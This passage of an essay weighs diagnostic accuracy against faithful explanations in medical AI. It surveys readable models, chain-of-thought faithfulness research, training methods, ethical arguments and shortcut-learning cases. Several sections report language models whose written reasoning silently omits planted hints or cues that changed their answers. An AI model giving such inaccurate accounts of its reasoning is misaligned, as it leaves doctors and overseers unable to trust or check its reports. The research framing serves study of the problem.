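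Another model in the project learned readable rules, and one of them was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. This was true in the data because patients with both conditions usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to send them home would have removed the care that kept them alive. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern from the same records, but nobody could read the network to check. The researchers might have corrected it for asthma, but they could not correct similar faults they hadn't found. They decided that the network was too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression despite its lower score.

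Caruana and colleagues went back to the problem with a newer kind of readable model, a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions:

g(risk) = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here b is a constant, each fᵢ is a curve fitted to one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of features. The fixed function g converts a probability into a score, so that the parts can be added. A doctor can view every fᵢ and fᵢⱼ as a graph. The score is exactly the sum of their values and b, so the graphs accurately show how the model reached its prediction.

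Using records of 14,199 patients, they compared this model with simpler ones and with two black boxes that combine many decision trees:

| Model | People can read it | AUC for pneumonia deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 |
| Additive model, single features only | Yes | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.858 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.849 |

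The readable model with pairs did slightly better than either black box, although the table included no neural network. The asthma effect appeared again, this time on a graph where a doctor could see it and either remove it or set it by hand. Removing it would probably lower the model's AUC on the old records, because the asthma patients in those records did die less often. The edited model would still be safer for deciding whom to admit, so the unedited model's measured accuracy overstates its value to the hospital.

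Cynthia Rudin made a general argument from results like these in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). For tabular data, with a row for each patient and a column for each meaningful measurement, Rudin reports that complex and simple methods often differ little in accuracy once the data is well prepared. An analyst who can read a model also notices errors in the data, fixes them and trains again, so the readable model may end up more accurate, an advantage that comparisons on a fixed dataset don't measure.

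Rudin also argues that if a dataset allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, at least one of them is likely to be simple enough to read. One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. A list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted rearrest about as well. This is not guaranteed for a particular dataset, and Rudin accepts that finding the simple model can take heavy computation and expert time, so a hospital may have to do more work to get a readable model without losing accuracy.

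Readable models are harder to build for images, because a single pixel has no medical meaning. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues trained a network to estimate features that a radiologist would name on a knee X-ray, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and then to grade arthritis from those estimates alone. Its typical error was about 0.42 of a grade, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. The same design misidentified the species in 20% to 24% of bird photographs, depending on how they trained it, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. The restriction did not reduce accuracy when the named features contained the information the task needed. However, people had to label those features in the training images, and the first step, from pixels to bone spurs, was still a black box.

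The trade-off is much steeper for language models. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models in which nearly all the connections between units were zero. Researchers could then trace by hand how a model did a simple job, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The parts of the model that did the job were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. But at a given size, removing more connections made the model worse at predicting text. Larger models improved the trade-off between readability and performance, though Gao and colleagues could not keep them readable beyond tens of millions of active connections. MedGemma-4B, one of the smaller medical models in the tests above, has about 4 billion. Gao and colleagues also estimate that sparse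 models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability.

### Are more accurate language models less faithful?

For now, a hospital that wants a language model has to choose among black boxes, and studies disagree about whether the more accurate ones explain themselves better or worse. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks studied. *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ley, Tanneru and colleagues, 2024) found GPT-4 much more accurate than GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B but poor on faithfulness. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) tested 75 models and found that the larger and more capable ones were more faithful on every measure.

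Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Ley and colleagues used Lanham and colleagues' early answering test, which cuts a model's reasoning short and checks whether the model already gives its final answer. If it does, the rest of the reasoning was unnecessary, and the faithfulness score goes down. GPT-4 answered the questions in TruthfulQA equally well with and without written reasoning, so it scored low by definition. A cardiologist who recognises a heart attack at a glance would also score low, however honestly she listed her reasons afterwards.

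Siegel and colleagues instead inserted a word into the question and checked whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentioned the word. In one of their examples, a man is sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building, and the task is to determine whether the man is outdoors. The model assigned a 99.8% probability to the answer that the text didn't give enough information to tell. When the researchers added "greyish" before "building", the model assigned a 93.8% probability to the man being outdoors, and its explanation did not mention the colour.

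A model could pass a crude version of this test by repeating the whole question in every explanation. To prevent that, Siegel and colleagues measured the correlation between whether the word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. Repeating the question then earns no credit, because the explanation mentions words that didn't change the answer as often as words that did.

In Barez and colleagues' terms, early answering tests causal relevance and the inserted word tests completeness. Both sets of findings could be true, because a stronger model may well need its written reasoning less and also report influences on its answer more fully. Siegel and colleagues' result is more relevant to a doctor worried about response B, because the fault there is an unmentioned influence. Their test conditions still differ from a hospital's. The models had at most 72 billion parameters,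 and random words rarely changed the answers, whereas a referral letter is likely to change them.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists further studies on each side. It suggests a similar explanation for the negative results: strong models can reach the right answer even when the researcher has damaged their reasoning. Scores also vary by task, from under 10% on some to over 60% on others in the work of Lanham and colleagues. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) separates two questions that such tests can conflate: whether a model needs its reasoning to answer, and whether wrong reasoning makes the answer wrong too.

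Different measures of faithfulness can rank the same two models in opposite orders on the same questions. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) examined science questions on which a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases, and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so in 54.3%. But when the researchers blocked each model's access to its own reasoning, DeepSeek's answers changed more, so DeepSeek looked more faithful by that measure. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier comparison that also found that measures disagreed on the same data.

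There is little medical evidence comparing models. Ji, Guo and colleagues built MedOmni-45° (2025), a benchmark of 1,804 medical questions, each with a plain version and seven versions containing a misleading hint. They tested seven models and plotted a safety score, based on faithfulness and resistance to the hints, against accuracy. A model with equal scores would lie on the 45-degree line. No model was above the line, and the closest was QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, at 43.81 degrees.

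Ji and colleagues call this a consistent trade-off between safety and performance. The angle doesn't establish one, because it only compares the two scores within a model. A model that was equally poor at both would sit on the line, and seven models could all lie below it even if the more accurate ones were also safer. Their definition of faithfulness also requires the reasoning to agree with medical facts, so a model that truthfully reports bad reasoning, as in response C, would lose marks.

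A developer can also raise accuracy without changing the model by sampling several answers and taking the most common one. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) tested this on 100 school mathematics problems, and counted reasoning as faithful if the model gave a different answer when told to reply without reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy, one sample | Accuracy, five samples | Faithfulness, one sample | Faithfulness, five samples |
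|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 90% | 0.540 | 0.510 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 74.3% | 0.270 | 0.891 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 86% | 0.260 | 0.212 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% | not given here | 0.440 | 0.541 |

The large exchange of accuracy for faithfulness in Claude's row is more likely a fault in the data than a real effect. Mehta scored each sample separately, and drawing more samples from the same model should not change how often a sample differs from the answer given without reasoning. A majority vote on 100 problems also can't produce an accuracy of 74.3%, so that figure presumably covers fewer problems than the one beside it. The other three models show small changes in faithfulness in both directions.

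Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, compared responses instead of models. They worked out which earlier steps each reasoning step logically requires, then measured how strongly the model's prediction of that step depended on everything it had already written. Unfaithfulness is the fraction of this dependence that comes from steps the logic doesn't require. On mathematics and multi-step reasoning questions, unfaithfulness had only a weak or inconsistent relation to whether the answer was correct. At the level of the final answer, it consistently rose with the model's uncertainty.

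That is roughly the reverse of the medical deletion test described earlier, which scored unstable answers as more faithful. Liu and colleagues' measure treats the question as given and counts only dependence on earlier reasoning, so it would not detect a referral letter's direct effect on the answer.

### What happens when one model is trained to be faithful

Early attempts to make models more faithful went badly. Ley and colleagues put examples of faithful reasoning in the prompt, trained models further on such examples (fine-tuning), and altered the models' internal activity as they ran. Examples in the prompt usually raised the early-answering score but often lowered accuracy. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B for TruthfulQA also raised the early-answering score but cut accuracy by about 20%. Altering internal activity achieved almost nothing.

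The trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness was not consistent. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on plain questions and correct answers raised its TruthfulQA accuracy from 64% to 83%, and its faithfulness score rose slightly too, from 0.30 to 0.35. Part of the apparent trade-off also comes from how faithfulness is measured. A model scores well on early answering if it can't answer without its reasoning, so it can improve its score by losing the ability to answer directly.

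In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the clearest measurement of a trade-off inside one model. They cut off a model's reasoning a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, and had three other models continue from each point. They rewarded the first model each time another model reached the same answer, right or wrong, on the idea that reasoning others can follow to the same answer is more likely to be what led the first model to it.

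In the main test of faithfulness, the researchers added a hint worded as the user's opinion. When the hint changed an answer, they checked whether the model disclosed this in its reasoning. Training only for reasoning that others could follow raised the disclosure rate by 4.1 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and 3.7 in Phi-4, but lowered accuracy by 3.2 and 2.2 points. Training only for correct answers raised accuracy and lowered the disclosure rate. Training with a single reward for both goals left Qwen3-14B worse on both measures than it was before training.

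They then separated the two goals. They first trained each model to write reasoning that others could follow, then trained it to answer correctly, leaving the reasoning text out of the second round's training target. On average, this raised disclosure by 2.5 points in both models and accuracy by 1.8 and 1.5 points. So the loss of accuracy came at least partly from how they had trained the models. These are small changes on small tests, though. One test had 120 questions, so two points of accuracy is two or three questions.

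Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, got much larger gains in disclosure. They ran a model on each question with and without a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option. A second model read the first model's reasoning from the run with the cue and predicted its answer in the run without it. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to admit the cue's influence, and training favoured the rewrite over the original.

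After this training, a model was asked whether a woman was wrong to eat the doughnut her husband was saving. It first reasoned that most people would find it wrong, then wrote that it would adjust its answer to match the user's opinion, and said that it wasn't wrong. Before training, it had given the same answer without mentioning the user's influence. The method teaches a model to admit the influence of bad cues, but not to resist them. In response D, the woman with the clot would still be diagnosed with pneumonia, but her doctor could read that the diagnosis came from the letter.

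Hase and Potts scored the reader by multiplying the share of influenced answers it flagged by the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly did not flag, then taking the square root. This score rose by about 35 points for gpt-oss-120b, and accuracy usually stayed within one or two points. In a separate check, they trained this model on school science questions and tested it on harder science and engineering ones. Accuracy went from 90.2% to 90.1%, while the reader's score rose from 0.613 to 0.837. They did not also train for correctness, and suspect that doing so would remove the small accuracy losses seen elsewhere.

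A smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, trained on general-knowledge questions, also improved on the medical questions of MedQA, from 0.247 to 0.718. The improvement did not extend to every kind of influence. In a similar experiment with Qwen3-235B, the score rose only from 53% to 57% when a cue argued against an option instead of for one. Prediction improved by about two points when the second version was a related question instead of the same question without a cue. Rewarding admissions too heavily can also make the model follow cues more often, since it can only admit an influence that exists, and Hase and Potts had to set the reward to avoid this.

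Jia and colleagues kept the same reward but changed how the model learns from it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, rewarding a correct answer strengthens whatever produced it, including any route from the question to the answer that bypasses the reasoning. In their most successful method, only the reasoning text contributes directly to the update. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics without hints, then added wrong hints at test time.

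Without hints, the model trained with the new method was as accurate throughout as the one trained the ordinary way. Both followed wrong hints about equally often. Under ordinary training, the model mentioned the hints less and less, while under the new method the reasoning for about 90% of the answers that followed a hint contained some trace of it. Two of the team's other methods needed too much extra computation to use at this size, a drawback that accuracy figures don't show.

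Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, went further by training the model to answer from its reasoning, then blocking its access to the question while it answered. Faithfulness rose by an average of 37% relative to the best competing methods, with average accuracy about equal to theirs, at 74.9% and 74.8%. Those methods also used fine-tuning, so the comparison does not show how accuracy compares with that of a model that hasn't been fine-tuned. Information from the question can also get past the block, because the model has access to the question while writing its reasoning, and its internal record of that reasoning can carry information that the words leave out, possibly including a doctor's guess.

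### The best achievable combinations

Economists would describe the choice with a frontier. If we plot every version of a model by accuracy and faithfulness, the frontier consists of the versions that no other version beats on one measure without losing on the other. Sivakumaran and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B in enough ways to sketch one. These are averages over their four sets of reasoning problems:

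| What Qwen3-14B was trained for | Accuracy | Hint disclosed when it changed the answer | Early-answering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.43 |
| Correct answers only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.39 |
| Both goals, trained separately | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.46 |
| Both goals in one reward | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.43 |
| Reasoning that others can follow | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.48 |
| Disclosing hints only | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.39 |

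The original model is not on the frontier, since training it for each goal separately improved it on every measure. A developer starting from that model does not yet have to choose between accuracy and faithfulness. A developer starting from the version trained only for correct answers can gain nearly five points of disclosure by giving up one point of accuracy, but giving up the next five points of accuracy adds only 1.5 points of disclosure.

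How the model in the last row compares with the original depends on which measure the buyer trusts. Training directly for disclosure gave by far the highest disclosure rate, but the early-answering score fell below the original model's. A buyer who trusts the early-answering score would find this version worse than the original in every respect. It may have learned to mention hints without relying any more on the rest of its reasoning.

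Researchers have measured these points for logic puzzles, murder mysteries and similar problems, on open models of 14 billion parameters. For medicine they have only partial data. MedOmni-45° gives one point for each of seven different models, and the MedQA result from Hase and Potts gives the gain in disclosure but not the corresponding change in diagnostic accuracy. Three of the five training studies judged success largely by whether the model disclosed a planted hint or cue, and the other two by whether its answer depended on its written reasoning. A frontier based on disclosed hints would help a hospital worried about referral letters, but it would not show how much accuracy would be lost by making a model report truthfully how much weight it gave to a fever, a swollen calf or a recent operation.

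## The case for putting accuracy first

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued against a general rule of giving up some correct diagnoses to get truthful explanations from medical AI. In London's view, medicine does not require explanations of how its drugs work, and requiring them of AI would harm patients.

### The comparison with drugs

London starts from the fact that doctors often don't know why their treatments work. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) quotes London's two main examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and are still unsure why it works.

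Doctors could justify these prescriptions because they had evidence that patients got better. The most trusted evidence comes from randomised controlled trials, which use chance to decide who gets the treatment. This tends to spread age, severity of illness and everything else evenly between the groups, so a large difference in outcomes probably comes from the treatment. A trial can therefore show that a drug works even if nobody knows how.

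London also describes cases in which a convincing explanation did harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning. A series of trials eventually showed that the theory was false. In another case, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because these people had more cancer and more deaths than the comparison group.

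Doctors' judgement is often opaque too. A doctor treating an elderly patient with several illnesses may find no trial that fits the case and have to rely on experience that a colleague can't inspect. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, similarly says in the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives* that people recognise a handwritten digit without being able to explain how.

London concludes that hospitals should judge a model as they judge a drug, by testing whether it does a particular job better than the alternatives. A less accurate model misses more disease or sends more healthy people for needless tests, so London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) makes the same charge against those who prefer accurate black boxes.

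Hinton put the choice more starkly on Twitter in 2020. He asked people to imagine that they had cancer and could choose between a black-box AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate and a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate, and whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal. At those rates, a ban would mean ten fewer cures in every hundred patients, which is hard to defend for the sake of an explanation. But Hinton assumed that the cure rates are known and apply to the person choosing, and a hospital would have to establish both. He also left out the possibility of an AI surgeon that can explain its decisions and has a slightly lower cure rate, such as 89%.

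The comparison with drugs is also weak because it confuses not knowing how a treatment works with not knowing the reasons for a decision about a particular patient. A psychiatrist who can't explain how lithium works can still justify prescribing it to a patient who has had episodes of mania, because trials show that it helps such patients. But a doctor who accepts a black-box diagnosis of pulmonary embolism may not know which of the patient's findings led to it. London's point about clinical judgement partly answers this objection, since doctors can't always fully explain their decisions either. However, a colleague can ask a doctor whether she noticed the patient's recent operation, and can usually learn something from the answer.

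London also responds to the example of the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk. The model correctly predicted who dies under usual care, but it had no data on who would die if sent home. London would restrict each model to the decision it has passed tests for, and warns that a readable model can tempt doctors to mistake a correlation for a cause. The restriction would have prevented the harm if someone had noticed that the prediction and the decision were different. In the original project, the researchers noticed because one of their models had rules they could read.

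### Trusting a reliable process

London's argument is mainly about which tools medicine should adopt, but a doctor also needs to know when to believe a particular result. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that she may believe it if it comes from a process that is usually right. They imagine a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. If the program is reliable, staff are justified in trusting the dose even though they can't follow the calculation.

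They call this view computational reliabilism and define it by comparing two probabilities:

P(next results trustworthy | reliable system) > P(next results trustworthy | unreliable system that was right by luck)

The definition distinguishes a good record from a lucky one, and Durán and Jongsma use four kinds of evidence to tell them apart in practice. Developers compare the program's results with known solutions and experimental data, check whether a result holds when the program's assumptions change, look at how similar systems have performed in use, and ask experts to judge the system. None of this requires tracing how the program arrived at a particular dose.

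In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) objects that the definition sets too low a bar. If the old program got 50% of doses right, a new one that got 55% right could count as reliable. Grote also finds the four kinds of evidence too vague to apply, because Durán and Jongsma don't say how much accuracy or stability is enough. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) reply that others can add to the list and rank its items, and they accept Grote's suggestion of including a measure of the model's uncertainty. They still give no threshold, so a hospital would have to set one for each use.

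The original paper is also unclear about transparency. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that it says trust does not require transparency but elsewhere calls transparency necessary for establishing reliability. The reply to reviewers takes the first position and presents reliabilism as an alternative to making the algorithm transparent.

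Durán and Jongsma do not think a reliable result is enough to determine what a doctor should do. Suppose an algorithm predicts that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to prevent the infection, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups can say they are putting safety first. They would still disagree about which harm to accept even if the algorithm's risk estimate were perfectly calibrated, and explaining how the algorithm reached it might not settle the disagreement either.

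### Explanations that mislead

A second argument for putting accuracy first is that the available explanations aren't worth giving up accuracy for. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that current explanation methods offer false hope to anyone who wants to understand a decision about an individual patient. A heat map may highlight the right part of a chest X-ray, but the doctor can't tell whether the network responded to a shadow in the lung, the edge of the heart or a quirk of the scanner. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommended testing the model thoroughly instead.

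Boris Babic and colleagues argued the same year that post hoc explanations create a false sense of understanding. A separate algorithm produces a plausible account of the black box, and the doctor who reads it wrongly believes she understands the black box itself. They advised health professionals to be wary of such explanations and to focus on whether the model is safe and effective.

Grote describes a 2018 experiment that supports these doubts. Julius Adebayo and colleagues made heat maps for a trained network and for an untrained one with random internal settings. The maps often looked much the same. A map that barely changes without training can't be showing what the network learned. Other researchers later found the same problem with medical images. Grote adds that an unexpected highlight could be a fault or a real sign of disease that doctors have overlooked.

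Durán and Jongsma object more generally that if a second program explains the first, a doctor needs some reason to believe the second, which may be just as hard to follow. A third program to explain the second would raise the same problem. But researchers can stop this regress by running perturbation tests on an explanation tool, which they can do without understanding its code. A tool that keeps passing these tests can be trusted on the same grounds that Durán and Jongsma recommend for any other program.

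This second argument counts against bad explanations, but it doesn't establish that hospitals should buy black boxes. Cynthia Rudin also distrusts post hoc explanation tools, and she concludes that hospitals should use readable models. The argument is strongest where no readable model performs well and the available explanations fail their tests. In those cases, requiring every product to display an explanation would reduce accuracy or take more money or time, and it would give doctors something they shouldn't rely on.

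### Microsoft's diagnostic system

A study of the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, suggests how much accuracy may be at stake. Most medical models receive all the information about a patient at once. MAI-DxO instead selects questions, examinations and tests, and revises its assessment as the results arrive, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

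The test used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study, describes how the researchers turned each case into a simulated consultation. A language model called the Gatekeeper held the case file and released information only when the doctor or AI system asked for it. The doctor or system also had to decide when to stop and give a diagnosis.

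In MAI-DxO, one language model plays five doctors, whose jobs the technology site DoNews describes in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026). One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and another chooses up to three tests per round. A third looks for evidence against the favoured diagnosis. The fourth watches costs, and the fifth checks the reasoning for contradictions.

DoNews also retells the paper's case of a patient who had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve problems, ordered several tests and diagnosed a mixture of causes. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with the patient's earlier gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit, and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

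This case suits the argument for accuracy because the blood test confirms scurvy whether or not the five simulated doctors' discussion faithfully describes how the model reached that diagnosis. When a cheap and safe test can check the answer before treatment starts, a doctor has less need to know where the answer came from.

MAI-DxO diagnosed about 83% of the cases correctly, compared with about 36% for physicians who were allowed to look things up. If the difference held in practice, refusing to use the system would mean about 47 fewer correct diagnoses for every 100 such patients. That is a lot to give up for an explanation, but few people who want faithful explanations are asking doctors to use no AI at all. Training a model to disclose what influenced it may reduce accuracy far less. In the experiments by Hase and Potts described earlier, accuracy usually changed by no more than one or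 two points, although they measured it on test questions and not on patients.

The 47-point difference also depends on the comparison group. The physicians were generalists, who in a hospital would normally call in specialists for cases like these. The earlier version of the study reported that the system was four times as accurate as experienced physicians, while the *Science* version reports that it was a little over twice as accurate. All of the cases were unusual and had a diagnosis to find, so the score doesn't measure how often the system would pursue a rare disease in someone with a minor illness.

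The test was also easier than hospital practice in other ways. The Gatekeeper drew its answers from a case file, whereas patients forget things and contradict themselves. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports a score of 80% on a separate set of emergency cases, but adds that the simulation did not show how patients would fare. According to Begeek's *DxO* (2026), the system's gains were limited in emergencies and depended heavily on the underlying language model. Microsoft plans to compare the system's recommendations with those of doctors at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

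Researchers at that hospital and Harvard Medical School have already tested an older model, OpenAI's o1, on records of real emergency patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the model matched and often outperformed doctors when researchers graded its diagnoses at three points between arrival and admission. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) recommends using such models to supplement doctors' judgement until researchers have tested them on new patients as they arrive.

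Accuracy also depends on which part of the job researchers measure. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) covers a study by Arya Rao and colleagues in which models did well at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms. A doctor who sees the woman with chest pain before any scan needs that list to decide which scan to order. A model chosen for its final diagnoses might not be the best one to use at that stage.

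### Where a model differs from a drug

An aspirin tablet works the same way from year to year, but Véliz and colleagues point out that many algorithms change as they receive new information, so the results of a trial of last year's version may not apply to this year's. A model that never changes can also go out of date. They imagine one that has correctly learned that living near a toxic factory predicts severe cancer. If the factory closes five years later, the model may keep using the address as a warning sign and overestimate how serious these patients' cancers are.

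Moving a model to another hospital can cause similar problems. Grote accepts that researchers can often apply a drug trial's results to similar patients elsewhere, but says a model's accuracy may fall even at another hospital in the same city. For example, a model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but when researchers took it to a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many photographs it couldn't grade.

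Defenders of accuracy reply that hospitals should test for this. London wants developers to try a model on data from varied settings, find the conditions where it fails, and keep auditing it after doctors start using it. Durán and Jongsma also expect reliability to vary between institutions. They cite IBM's cancer system Watson for Oncology, which was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. A hospital that follows this advice could detect the Thai lighting problem in its first week, without any explanation from the model.

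Slower failures are harder to catch, especially with few patients. If a small hospital confirms 20 pulmonary embolisms in a year and the model detected 18 of them, the observed detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. To narrow that range, the hospital would need to pool its results with other hospitals' or wait for years, and some patients might come to harm in the meantime.

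Better accuracy may also fail to help patients. A model might find more small tumours that would never have made anyone ill, and surgeons might then remove them. Véliz and colleagues note that such overtreatment is hard to identify, because a patient who had an unnecessary operation looks like one saved by the operation. They argue that only randomised trials can reveal it, not the evidence Durán and Jongsma rely on.

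This objection has less force against London, who asks for prospective trials that measure outcomes patients care about. Grote credits London for this. By that standard, Microsoft's system is at the stage of a drug that has done well in the laboratory, and London reports that roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval. The comparison with drugs therefore supports the trial at Beth Israel Deaconess but gives hospitals no reason to rely on the system before trials show that patients benefit.

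Averages can also hide failures. Suppose a model is right about 900 of 1,000 patients but wrong about all 50 whose referral letters contain a wrong guess. Its accuracy is 90%, but it is useless as a second opinion for the patients who most need one. Similarly, a drug that helps on average in a trial may harm some of the people who take it. The usual remedy, which Grote finds in recent proposals for auditing algorithms, is to look at errors separately in groups that health services have tended to neglect.

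A breakdown by age, sex or ethnicity would not reveal a problem with referral letters. Running the same files with and without the letters could reveal it, even if the model gives no explanation. Supporters of accuracy can therefore check what a model depends on without trusting what it writes. But someone has to suspect the letters first, and a model that truthfully mentioned them in its explanations would give the hospital a reason to run the test.

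Better testing can't answer every objection. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* accepts that doctors may rely on treatments they don't understand, but argues that medicine is also a relationship between people, and that a black box leaves patients without answers to important questions about their care. Durán and Jongsma reply that a patient mainly needs to discuss the options, their risks and what she values. They recommend that systems rank several suitable treatments instead of giving only one. This gives the patient a real choice, but a ranking could still contain the kind of hidden judgements about pain or length of life that Véliz and colleagues warn may lie behind a black box's recommendation.

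### Present and future patients

One view holds that accuracy is enough to justify treating today's patient, because the aim of a clinical decision is the best possible outcome as often as possible. On this view, explanation matters mostly for future patients. Doctors who learn why a treatment works, or why a finding predicts a disease, can improve care for people whom the current model handles badly. Hospitals may therefore use an accurate black box now, provided that research into the causes continues.

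This view asks for explanations of disease, and a faithful account of a model is only a starting point for them. If a model predicts kidney failure from a pattern that no doctor has noticed, researchers need to know which pattern it is before they can study the cause. Someone also has to do that research, and a hospital that buys whichever system scores highest gives the seller little reason to pay for it.

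Knowing what a model based its diagnosis on can also help future patients, even without a new theory of disease. In response B, the model took its diagnosis from the family doctor's guess. If the hospital had known that, it could have removed such guesses from patients' files before the next patient arrived with a wrong one.

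## The case for requiring explanations

People who want medical AI to explain its outputs give four main reasons: explanations could expose models that reach correct answers for bad reasons, help doctors make better use of a model's advice, let patients make informed choices, and let a doctor or hospital take responsibility for mistakes. Some of these arguments work only if the explanation is faithful, while others require only a sound medical justification, even if the model never used it.

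### Models that are right for the wrong reasons

In 2020 many research groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Three researchers at the University of Washington doubted these results because, in many of the training datasets, the X-rays of COVID-19 patients all came from one source and the other X-rays all came from another. A network could therefore score well by recognising the source instead of the disease.

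In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Other groups had mostly published instructions for building their models, not the models themselves, so the team trained and audited hundreds of variants, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Their first dataset followed the usual approach, taking positive images from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific papers and websites, and negative images from a US hospital's collection of 112,120. In their second dataset, the positive and negative images all came from the region around Valencia in Spain.

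Networks trained on the first dataset did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did worse on images from other sources, which the team had not expected with training data from a single region. Simpler models had the same problem, as did models tested only on positive images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

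To find out what had caused the drop in performance, DeGrave and colleagues made heat maps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted the edges of the image, the outline of the heart, or the marker that tells readers the patient's left from right. Then they edited the images to check. When they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the network's estimated odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose about a million-fold for the negative one. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the odds for the positive image as much, and only four raised the odds for the negative image as much. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in the positive X-rays, also raised the odds.

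Probably few patients were harmed. DeGrave told the university's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of such models was likely "rare or nonexistent", because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one of the models, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, though perhaps only for research.

A justification would not have exposed this fault. Suppose each network had come with a language model that wrote, "Cloudy patches in both lungs suggest COVID-19." Radiologists would have found cloudy patches in many of the positive X-rays and accepted the justification. To find the left-right markers, someone needed evidence of what the networks had used.

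As defenders of accuracy can point out, testing at a second hospital revealed the problem with the markers without any explanation, but it would not reveal every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found similar differences in patient positioning between positive and negative X-rays in both datasets, so a network that relied on positioning could keep part of its score at the new hospital.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, explain why more testing may not help. One model might recognise disease while another recognises positioning. If the two features agree in every available group of patients, the models make identical predictions and get identical test results. Their predictions would differ only for an unusual patient, such as a sick person positioned the way healthy people usually are. Researchers would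 have to create that case by editing an image, or find a ward that positions everyone the same way.

A faithful explanation could lead them to look for such a patient. It would not show them that positioning is a bad reason, because a heat map highlights a marker in the same way as a diseased lung. Oh and Jin stress that this judgement has to come from knowledge of medicine and of how people collected the images. It is easy to make for a letter in the corner of the image but much harder for an unfamiliar pattern in the lung.

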